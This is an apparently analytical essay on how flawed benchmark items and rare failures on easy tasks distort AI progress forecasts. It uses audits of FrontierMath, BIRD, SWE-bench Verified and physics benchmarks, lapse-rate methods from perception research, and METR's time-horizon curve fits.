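The assumption that no model can pass a flawed problem is reasonable here because the problems are free-response. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the problem the writer intended had a different answer.

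Rescaling also affects how much weight a score should get. Only about 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were sound, so the rescaled score of 92 percent has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A program that treats it as a score on 290 problems will calculate a standard error of 1.6 points and give the score too much weight.

Before anyone has audited a benchmark, the share of problems that any model has ever solved gives a rough lower limit for the maximum. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, this share was 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 42 percent, which is consistent with a maximum of 60 percent. But the share rises with the number of attempts, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* mentions evidence that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. If models pass a flawed problem by luck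 5 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that they pass it at least once in 20 attempts, and it would then count as fully passable. With enough attempts, the share can therefore exceed the true maximum.

Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but all scored higher.

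Scores on the corrected version directly test the rescaling. The table takes GPT-5.4 Pro's results from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest — 2026-06-18* (2026) and GPT-5.5's from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model and tier | Raw score, old version | Rescaled score | Score, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 88% | 82% |
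| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35% | 59% | about 75% |

The rescaled scores are much closer to the new results than the raw scores are, but they are still 5 to 16 points off. The largest gap comes from only about 29 sound problems, so five problems would account for it. The set-ups may also have differed. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the rescaled scores are slightly too high, perhaps because it passed a few flawed problems or because the corrected problems are harder than the others. On Tiers 1 to 3, a maximum of 61 percent instead of 57 would have made the rescaled score match the new result.

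### How errors in the maximum grow near saturation

A small error in d can make a large difference in logits, the scale on which a logistic trend is straight, even when the difference in percentage points is small. For example, a raw score of 85 percent rescales to 94.4 percent if the maximum is 90 percent, and to 92.4 percent if the maximum is 92 percent.

With a floor of zero, the logit of the rescaled score is

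ln(y/(d − y)),

and its derivative with respect to d is −1/(d − y). At y = 0.85 and d = 0.90, the derivative is −20, so an error of 0.02 in d moves the logit by about 0.4. With a slope of 1.5 per year, that is 0.27 years, or roughly three months of progress. At y = 0.45, the same error is worth less than two weeks.

If the assumed maximum is too low, the model appears further along the curve than it is, and if it is too high, the model appears further back. The next table gives the exact shifts for a true maximum of 90 percent.

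| Raw score | Correct rescaled score | Shift if d is set at 88% | Shift if d is set at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50.0% | 0.4 months ahead | 0.3 months behind |
| 70% | 77.8% | 0.8 months ahead | 0.8 months behind |
| 80% | 88.9% | 1.8 months ahead | 1.5 months behind |
| 85% | 94.4% | 4.1 months ahead | 2.7 months behind |
| 87% | 96.7% | 8.8 months ahead | 4.1 months behind |

Near saturation, an error of two points in the raw score has almost the same effect as an error of two points in the ceiling d. But chance errors in the scores differ from model to model and partly cancel out, while an error in d pushes every late score in the same direction, so adding more models doesn't average it out.

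The FrontierMath audit shows how large such an error can be. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a human review still under way. A forecaster who used that figure would have set the maximum at 67 percent and rescaled GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 52.4 percent to 79 percent instead of 92 percent. The difference is 1.1 logits, or nine months at a slope of 1.5 logits per year.

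A forecaster can limit the effect of an error in the maximum, d, by fitting the raw scores with a probability distribution for d, instead of dividing them by a single value and treating the results as exact. This fit can also handle raw scores above the assumed maximum, whereas division turns them into values above 100 percent, which have no logit.

### Turning a random audit into a prior

The simplest way to get such a distribution is to draw items at random from the whole benchmark and have experts check them. Suppose they check 50 items and find four flawed. The estimated flaw rate, ε, is 8 percent, but with such a small sample the margin of error is wide.

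The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval contains every flaw rate reasonably compatible with the result, here from 2.2 to 19.2 percent. If the true rate were 2.2 percent, the chance of finding four or more flawed items would be only 2.5 percent, and if it were 19.2 percent, the chance of finding four or fewer would also be 2.5 percent. If models can't pass any flawed item, the ceiling is between 80.8 and 97.8 percent.

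To turn the audit into a prior, the forecaster can start by treating every flaw rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After four flawed items and 46 sound ones, the probability density of ε is proportional to

ε⁴(1 − ε)⁴⁶.

ε follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5/52, or 9.6 percent. The ceiling, d = 1 − ε, has a mean of 90.4 percent and a 95 percent interval from 81 to 97 percent. When fitting the trend, the forecaster adds 46 ln d + 4 ln(1 − d) to the log-likelihood of the scores, which penalizes ceilings that the audit makes unlikely.

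The prior also gives the probability that scores will never reach a given raw threshold, which is the probability that the ceiling is below it. That probability is 10 percent for a threshold of 85 percent and 41 percent for a threshold of 90 percent.

In the early years, nearly everything the forecaster knows about the ceiling comes from the audit. Checking fifty items gives a prior with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. In the running example, where the true ceiling is 90 percent, the scores alone gave a standard error of 45 points at the start of 2026 and 5 points at the start of 2027, when the best model was at 79 percent. Combining the audit with the scores reduces the standard error to about 4.0 points at the first date and 3.1 at the second.

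If the benchmark has only 200 items, the 50 checked items are a quarter of the total, so the interval is about 13 percent narrower. Checking every item removes the sampling error, but the experts can still make mistakes.

Expert audits of the same benchmark can differ by far more than sampling error would explain. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. They found 68 flawed, or 34 percent, with an exact confidence interval of about 27 to 41 percent. Earlier audits of the same development set had reported 7 percent and 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to different methods and definitions of an error, which the confidence interval from a single audit does not account for.

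They also built an automatic auditor, which compares the answer key with queries written by four language models. Scanning all 1,534 questions costs about 51 dollars. On the November 2025 version of BIRD, the auditor flagged 37.2 percent of the questions, but it catches only 86 percent of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 9 percent of the sound ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, allows for both kinds of mistake:

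ε = (flagged share − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate).

The corrected estimate is (0.372 − 0.09)/(0.86 − 0.09), or 37 percent, with an interval from 30 to 43. The correction changes almost nothing because the false alarms and missed errors happen to balance. The interval is about as wide as the one from the hand-checked sample because the two error rates come from only 200 hand-checked questions.

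The correction would matter much more on a cleaner benchmark. If only 3 percent of the questions were flawed, the same auditor would flag about 11 percent. A forecaster who used the uncorrected figure would set the ceiling at 89 percent instead of 97 percent.

### Flawed items that models can pass

Counting only the flawed items can make the ceiling look far too low, as it does for BIRD. If 37 percent of the questions are flawed and no system can pass those, the ceiling is 63 percent, but Zhou and colleagues report leading scores above 80 percent. If the leaderboard's hidden questions are about as flawed as the development set, the best systems must pass at least 46 percent of the flawed ones. One reason is that a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. For example, a query that does not remove duplicates gives the correct result on a database that has none.

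Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI first recommended and later rejected, disagreed on how many of its tasks are broken. OpenAI used an automatic filter to select 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, then found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. If nobody could pass the broken tasks, the ceiling would be 72.6 percent by the first count and 65.9 percent by the second.

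Much of the disagreement concerns tests that check too little. The human reviewers listed this as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so for 4.1 percent. These tasks don't lower the ceiling. Excluding them leaves 24.7 percent of tasks flagged by the human reviewers and 23.3 percent by the agent review, which gives ceilings of 75.3 and 76.7 percent. The best score, 80.3 percent, is above both, so the model that achieved it must have passed some of the remaining flagged tasks.

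An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by submitting a correct answer for each flawed item and recording whether the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts the correct answer for one of the four flawed items in the example, only three of the 50 items lower the ceiling, and the prior's mean rises from 90.4 to 92.3 percent. For coding tasks, the auditor should write several different correct solutions, because a strict test may accept only some of them.

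### Checking only the items that models fail

Auditors who sample items at random spend most of their time on sound ones. Many therefore check only the items that strong models get wrong, where flaws are much more common.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to check six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. On four of them, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, 250 in total. They attributed 143 of these failures to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model.

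This method is better for estimating d than ε. The model will nearly always fail an item that no correct answer can pass, so a thorough check of its failures should find almost all the marks that a perfect solver would lose. The check misses flawed items that the model passed, but most of those don't lower the ceiling. The exceptions are some of the items that the model passed from memory, by luck or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, because a perfect solver would fail them.

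The flaw rate among the failures does not apply to the whole benchmark. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the physicists found faults in 86 of the 98 failed questions, which is 88 percent of the failures but only 43 percent of all 202 questions. If no model can pass any of the 86, the ceiling is 57 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score of 47.3 percent rescales to 82 percent. The model scored 78.7 percent on the 116 questions that remained after Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty ones.

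The two figures are close, but the team removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which may favor that model. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3 points. A forecaster comparing models should check the failures of several of them.

Scores on PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems with rule-based marking, can't be corrected simply by dividing by an estimated maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13 to 95 percent after the corrections, but removing the 26 faulty questions out of 100 would have raised it only to about 18 percent. Most of the remaining change came from fixing the grader, which had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Similarly, on PHYBench, another benchmark, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and scored zero because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. When a grader makes such mistakes, the achievable maximum depends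 on how a model writes its answers, so it can differ between models. Marking the old answers again is safer.

The grader may also be the main problem on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on its 70 challenges in the published results. Ansari and colleagues checked 56 of them and wrote their own reference solutions, since the official ones are secret. By those solutions, the model scored 83 percent on the 56 even before they repaired any question. If it had failed all 14 unchecked challenges, it would still have scored 66 percent, twice the published figure, so the choice of challenges can't explain the difference. The new reference solutions could contain errors, though random errors would be unlikely to raise the score.

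### Expert scores and repaired versions

Another way to measure the maximum is to use an expert's score. In its study of whether software maintainers would accept AI-written repairs, METR also showed them the original human repairs. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34 percent would get a rescaled score of 50 percent.

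Rescaling by an expert's score is a sensible correction for strict or inconsistent reviewers, but that score isn't a true maximum. A model that writes better repairs than the original programmers could score above 100 percent. Flaws in the tests can also go unnoticed when an expert's work is the reference. The original repairs pass all of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, so METR's baseline for those tests is 100 percent. But the tests were written to accompany those repairs, and they may still reject other correct solutions.

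Scoring models on a repaired version of the benchmark avoids the division and shows whether the repairs changed more than the ceiling. CMT-Benchmark is a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Ansari and colleagues found 30 of them faulty, repaired 29 and removed one, so scores from before and after the repairs cover almost the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61 to 87 percent. If no faulty question could be passed, the ceiling before the repairs would have been 40 percent. The model's original score was 21 points above that, so it must have passed at least 35 percent of the faulty questions.

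A repaired version of a benchmark starts a new series, which is a drawback for forecasting. Developers withdraw old models, so a forecaster may be unable to test them on the new version and would then have to rescale their old scores. The forecaster can check how well rescaling works using models with results on both versions, as with FrontierMath. Repairs can also leave many errors in place. After BIRD's team revised its development set in November 2025, 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found remained.

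### The disputed maximum of SWE-bench Verified

The achievable maximum is especially hard to estimate for SWE-bench Verified, because two careful audits found different flaw rates and models have since scored above the ceilings that both audits seemed to imply.

In June 2025, Epoch AI found that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved 85 of the tasks, 17 percent of the total. It checked 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of 6 percent for the whole benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gave 10 percent. Epoch AI's final estimate was 5 to 10 percent. It still quotes that range on a page where it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

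In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI checked 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the 500) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 26, they checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining seven had other faults.

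| | Epoch AI, June 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks checked | 40 | 138 |
| Flawed tasks among them | 14 (35%) | 82 (59.4%) |
| Flaw rate for all 500 tasks | 5–10% | at least 16.4% |
| Ceiling if none can be passed | 90–95% | at most 83.6% |

OpenAI's flaw rate is a minimum because nobody checked the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those consistently, so any flaws in them hardly affect the ceiling. Applying the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark would give a ceiling of 41 percent, which models had long since passed.

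The audits' results differ partly because of which tasks were chosen and partly because of what counted as a flaw. Epoch began with tasks that five strong systems had all failed, while OpenAI included tasks that a single model sometimes failed. Chance also contributes to the difference. With 14 of 40 tasks invalid, the true share of invalid tasks among Epoch's 85 unsolved ones could be anywhere from 21 to 52 percent, or 3.5 to 8.8 percent of the whole benchmark. Even the top of that range is well below 16.4 percent.

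Later scores are above both sets of ceilings. Agentpedia lists five-trial averages of 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5, taken from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The Mythos 5 score is half a point above the highest ceiling in the table and 11.9 points, or about 60 tasks, above the ceiling from OpenAI's audit. If OpenAI's count is right, Mythos 5 passed at least 73 percent of the flawed tasks.

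Many of those tasks are probably solvable. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection could include tasks that o3 had solved in some of the 64 runs. A test may require a function name that the description leaves out, but a strong model can sometimes guess the name from the naming habits in the rest of the code. Better models should therefore pass more of these tasks without already knowing the answers.

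Memorised solutions are the other likely explanation. A model that passed all 418 tasks outside the flawed group, plus the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, would score 89.8 percent, so passes on such tasks could account for about half the excess. In OpenAI's tests for memorisation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. This shows that the model had seen the task, though it might have been able to solve it anyway.

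The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, so someone would have to read the passes on flawed tasks one at a time. A pass is strong evidence of memory when the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the description or the code and follows no obvious pattern, but not when the name is a natural choice.

The right maximum therefore depends on what is being forecast. For the raw leaderboard score, it must be at least about 95 percent, because Mythos 5 has scored that. Dividing that score by OpenAI's 83.6 percent would give 114 percent, which is impossible for a share of the sound tasks. For programming skill, the maximum is the score of a perfect solver with no memory of the tasks, which neither audit measured. A forecaster with results for each task can avoid the division by leaving out the 82 tasks known to be flawed and using the score on the other 418. However,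 models may have memorised solutions to those 418 too.

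## Allowing for rare failures on easy tasks

A strong model that fails one easy task in 200 has a ceiling of 99.5 percent. Even this small gap from 100 can matter, because METR fits its time horizons by maximum likelihood, which is so sensitive to unexpected failures that not allowing for them can distort the whole curve. Perception researchers call the rate of such failures the lapse rate. It resembles the slipping parameter of item response theory, but it belongs to the test-taker and applies to every task.

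### What one failure costs

The log-likelihood of a fit is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the curve assigned to the actual results. If the curve predicts success with probability p, a failure lowers the sum by −ln(1 − p). With a ceiling d, the predicted probability is dp, and a failure lowers the sum by −ln(1 − dp).

| Predicted success without a ceiling | Cost of a failure, d = 1 | Cost of a failure, d = 0.995 |
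|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 5.3 |

A ceiling of 0.995 keeps the predicted chance of failure at or above 0.5 percent, so the log loss from a single failure can't exceed −ln(0.005), or about 5.3. Without a ceiling, that loss grows without limit as the predicted chance of success approaches 1.

Raising the prediction for an easy task from 99.9 to 99.99 percent gains 0.0009 units for each success and loses 2.3 for each failure, so it takes more than 2,500 successes to offset one failure. A fit with d = 1 can avoid such losses only by predicting less success on easy tasks, so it flattens its slope. The ceiling also causes a small loss, about 0.005 units for each easy task that the model passes.

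A trend over time has the same weakness. Suppose a logistic curve predicts a score of 99.9 percent on a 200-question benchmark and the model gets 98 percent. The miss is only 1.9 points, but it lowers the log-likelihood by 8.2. The same miss at a predicted score of 50 percent would lower it by about 0.14. Least squares would penalize the two misses equally, so it is much less vulnerable to lapses.

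### Lapses in perception experiments

Perception researchers met this problem when they measured how well people detect faint signals. In a typical experiment, an observer chooses between two alternatives, one of which contains the signal. As the signal gets stronger, the proportion of correct answers rises from 50 percent, the guessing rate, towards a ceiling. This four-parameter curve has signal strength on the horizontal axis and a ceiling of 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate. Researchers had commonly fixed λ at zero.

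Wichmann and Hill (2001) show how one lapse can distort a fitted slope, using a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. Before the last trial, the observer has made no mistakes at the strongest signal, and the fitted slope is 1.045. Then the observer blinks and guesses wrongly. If the lapse rate λ is fixed at zero, this one trial reduces the slope to 0.560. If λ is estimated along with the slope, its estimate is 1.4 percent and the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

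They chose this example to make the effect large, so they also ran 672,000 simulated experiments with more ordinary designs. These had between 120 and 960 trials, true lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent, and seven ways of spreading the trials over signal strengths. With λ fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. The worst errors came from designs that included strong signals, where the curve predicts almost perfect performance.

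More trials reduced the random error but not the bias, so the wrong answer looked more certain. With 960 trials, the true value was often outside the 95 percent interval.

Wichmann and Hill recommended leaving λ free to vary between 0 and 6 percent. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias once there were at least 480 trials. The estimates of λ were poor because lapses are rare and most are indistinguishable from ordinary errors. They accepted this because they included λ only to protect the threshold and slope estimates from bias.

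### Why a free lapse rate can fail

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the test and confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes serious bias. But he could not reproduce Wichmann and Hill's solution. When he left the lapse rate free in the way they had suggested, both the thresholds and the slopes were still significantly biased. Prins explains in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the problem was especially bad when an adaptive method chose the signals. Such methods pick each signal based on earlier answers, and they may never present one strong enough to reveal the ceiling.

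*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page on the Palamedes Toolbox software for fitting these curves, simulates 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five signal strengths, with a true lapse rate of zero. Even at the strongest signal, the simulated observer is right only 85 percent of the time. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6 and 10 percent fit the results about equally well and differ noticeably only at signals stronger than any tested. After all 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates is only slightly narrower than it was before the experiment, and the most likely single value is 10 percent, far from the true rate of zero.

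As with a rising benchmark curve, a free ceiling helps only if the data reach the part of the curve where the ceiling matters.

Very easy trials provide that information. An error on a signal that no attentive observer could miss is almost certainly a lapse. Researchers call these trials "free trials" or "catch trials", and a few hundred of them would have been far more useful in the Palamedes example than more trials at the same five strengths. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that in a two-choice task, an observer who stops paying attention on 5 percent of trials still guesses half of those trials correctly, so the ceiling is 97.5 percent rather than 95 percent. Guessing hardly raises the ceiling on programming tasks, because a model that abandons one has almost no chance of passing by luck.

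Easy trials therefore make a lapse rate measurable, but they also distort the fit when it has no lapse rate. METR's tasks include many easy ones.

### METR's success curve

In March 2026, METR examined how much its time horizons depend on the shape of the curve. Its standard model gives the probability that an AI model passes a task as

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time that the task takes a person, and h and β are the AI model's own 50 percent time horizon and slope. The task length at which the success rate is 80 percent follows from the same two numbers and equals h(1/4)^(1/β). The fit uses about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, usually with eight attempts at each. Tasks from large families get less weight, in proportion to one over the square root of the family's size.

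Because the curve has a ceiling of 1, a failure on a very short task adds roughly β ln(h/t) to the loss, and lowering β always reduces this amount. METR found that AI models do sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them. To see how much this mattered, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

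Each curve has two parameters, so the two horizons determine it. The table uses horizons of 70 minutes and 12 hours for the real results, and 2 hours and 9 hours for the altered ones.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, short tasks all passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.3% | 99.94% |
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 90.9% | 96.5% |
| 1 hour | 81.4% | 88.3% |
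| 5 hours | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| 24 hours | 39.8% | 28.8% |

The paradox is easier to follow in reverse, starting from the altered results and putting the failures back:

1. With no short failures, the best slope is about 0.92. A failure on a ten-second task would then cost 7.5 units.
2. When the failures return, the fit reduces the slope to about 0.59, which lowers that cost to 5.0.
3. If the horizon stayed at 9 hours, the flatter curve would predict 59 percent success on five-hour tasks instead of 63. Opus 4.6 does better than that, so the fit moves the horizon to 12 hours, which brings the prediction back to 63.
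4. The flatter curve now predicts much more success on tasks of a day or longer. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results could contradict it.

Flattening the curve pivots it around a task length of about five hours. This lowers the predicted success rate on shorter tasks, which shortens the 80 percent horizon, and raises it on longer tasks, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon. For weaker models, the tasks extend well beyond the 50 percent horizon, which constrains the right side of the curve. METR reports that Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50 percent horizon fell substantially in this test.

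An earlier mistake at METR had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting program included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Even so, 9 hours is not a corrected estimate, because the test probably exaggerates the effect of lapses alone. The real curve predicts that about 9 percent of attempts at 15-minute tasks will fail, and at least some of those failures probably reflect real difficulty. The test removed those failures along with the lapses.

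### The alternatives METR tried

METR then fitted several other curves to the real results. For one, it multiplied the standard curve by 0.995, which it calls a reliability ceiling. The choice was inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but METR says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

In another version, METR combined this ceiling with a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to vary between tasks of the same length. This matters because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. METR set the variance of the success rate at 0.1 × p(1 − p), so eight attempts at a task provide as much information as about 4.7 independent ones.

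The true dependence between attempts at the same task may be much stronger. METR says that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was about 50 percent, the factor would be nearer 0.67 than 0.1, and eight attempts would give only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

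The fixed-slope curve has no ceiling but uses one value of β for all AI models, so a single model's failures can't flatten its curve much. METR also tried two curves that approach 100 percent more slowly or in a different way: a Cauchy curve, which has very thick tails, and a Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis. It also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares. Finally, it used four non-parametric methods, which assume no particular formula: a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, a local regression, a smooth curve that could only fall, and a sequence of falling straight lines.

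To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted results on the omitted family. The fixed-slope curve did best by squared error and by log-likelihood. The curve with a 0.995 ceiling, the standard curve, the Weibull curve and the local regression did about equally well. The results therefore support a common slope but give little reason to prefer a ceiling of 0.995 to one of 1.

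The next table compares four of the curves for Opus 4.6. METR published the adjusted horizons and their percentage changes. The unadjusted values are approximate and were calculated from those figures.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, adjusted for noise | 80%, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 7 h 38 min | 76 min |
| Ceiling of 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 min | 7 h 4 min | 85 min |
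| Fixed slope | 8.4 hours | 96 min | 7 h 51 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 min | 6 h 49 min | 74 min |

The ceiling shortens the unadjusted 50 percent horizon by about 7 percent, much less than the test with the altered results did. One likely reason is that 0.995 is still very close to 1. The standard fit's curve is already so flat that the penalty for failing a ten-second task is 5.0 units, and the ceiling only limits that penalty to 5.3. A ceiling of 0.98 would limit it to 3.9 and allow a steeper curve, but METR did not test one.

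The adjustment for noise deals with another cause of flat curves, which is error in the measured task lengths. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. For tasks whose length is only an estimate, the range is a quarter to four times. Some tasks labeled as short are therefore longer than their labels suggest, and failures on them look like lapses on easy tasks.

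METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment brings the four curves closer together, but it is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect than the ceiling. Removing the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, lowers the standard fit's 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. METR considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty and the shape of the curve a smaller one.

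### Fixed, shared or fitted for each model

Fixing the ceiling at 0.995 is simple and adds no parameter to the fit. Wichmann and Hill tested fixed lapse rates above zero in further simulations and found that the bias was insignificant only when the fixed value was within about one percentage point of the true one. By that standard, a ceiling of 0.995, which implies a lapse rate of 0.5 percent, would work for true lapse rates between 0 and 1.5 percent. The margin may be narrower for METR, which has nearly twice as many attempts per model as Wichmann and Hill's largest experiment and includes tasks with predicted success rates above 99.9 percent.

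They objected to any fixed lapse rate because people differ too much. Even for one experienced observer, fitted rates ranged from 0 to 5 percent. AI models probably differ as well.

Fitting a separate ceiling for each model would allow for this, but there is too little data to do so reliably. METR's suite has 66 very short tasks, so eight attempts at each gives 528 attempts per model. Even if the attempts are independent, a model with a true lapse rate of 0.5 percent would usually fail between zero and six of them, so its fitted ceiling could be anywhere from 98.9 to 100 percent. METR's cross-validation suggests that even a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it removes, so a separate ceiling would be hard to justify.

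Sharing one ceiling across models makes better use of the data. With 20 models there would be about 10,000 attempts at very short tasks, enough to measure a lapse rate of 0.5 percent to within about 0.15 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The Palamedes Toolbox recommends a shared lapse rate when one person takes part under several conditions, because lapses shouldn't depend on the signal. That argument is weaker for a lapse rate shared across different AI models.

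A one-minute task is trivial for Opus 4.6, but GPT-4, whose horizon is only about four minutes, may fail it because of its difficulty rather than a lapse. In perception research, *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* draws the same distinction, counting an error as a lapse only if it belongs to the curve's asymptote. An error on the easiest signals is not sufficient evidence of a lapse. A shared ceiling should therefore be estimated mainly from models whose horizons are far longer than the tasks.

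A hierarchical fit is a reasonable compromise. It gives each model its own lapse rate but assumes the rates come from a common distribution, so the estimated rate for a model with little evidence stays close to the average. Combining this with a common slope would be a natural next step, since the common slope predicted best and METR's list of alternatives doesn't include a fixed slope with a ceiling.

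Before fitting a lapse rate, a forecaster should check whether the failures are concentrated on particular tasks. With a lapse rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of two or more failures in eight independent attempts at the same easy task is less than one in a thousand. If a model fails an easy task eight times out of eight, the task is almost certainly flawed or the model lacks an ability it requires. Repairing or relabelling that task would be better than lowering the ceiling for all the others.

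### Thresholds close to the ceiling

With a ceiling, the task length at which the success rate equals p becomes

t = h((d − p)/p)^(1/β),

where h is now the midpoint of the curve. If h and the slope of 0.59 stay the same, lowering d from 1 to 0.995 shortens the 50 percent horizon by 2 percent and the 80 percent horizon by 4 percent. But it shortens the 99 percent horizon by more than two thirds, and a 99.5 percent horizon no longer exists. The ceiling's direct effect is therefore small at METR's usual thresholds, where it matters mostly through the slope, and very large for work that demands near-perfect reliability.

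For this reason, METR does not report 99 percent horizons. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken. If broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98 percent, as in METR's example, every model's estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero. The two-parameter curve also links the thresholds, so if a model improves only on very hard tasks, its curve can become flatter and its 80 percent horizon shorter.

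### Level shifts and crossing dates

A change in the curve may alter every model's horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. If the correction divides all horizons by f, the crossing date moves later by

log₂ f × doubling time.

If horizons double every 4.3 months, reducing them all by a quarter, such as from 12 hours to 9, delays the crossing by less than two months.

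There is good evidence that some errors change the estimated horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's figures, including failed attempts and uncertain estimates. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. At 4.3 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of growth.

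A level shift can still matter. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that 80 percent horizons should be roughly ten times shorter than METR's and says that this changes forecasts by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months. The paper's two definitions of the 80 percent horizon differ by even more, giving 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That factor of 26 equals 20 months, which matches the difference between the two dates that the paper's straight-line trend gives for an 80 percent horizon of one month.

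The correction for failures on short tasks mainly affects the newest model, so it changes the trend's slope rather than shifting all horizons equally. Consider a trend drawn through two points, o3 at 2 hours in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. The doubling time is 3.7 months, and the trend reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-April 2027. If both horizons were a quarter shorter, the date would be about seven weeks later. If only Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 9 hours, the doubling time rises to 4.5 months and the date moves to the end of August 2027, a delay of four and a half months. A trend through many models would move less, but the newest models strongly influence its slope, and their horizons depend most on how the curve treats a few failures on easy tasks.
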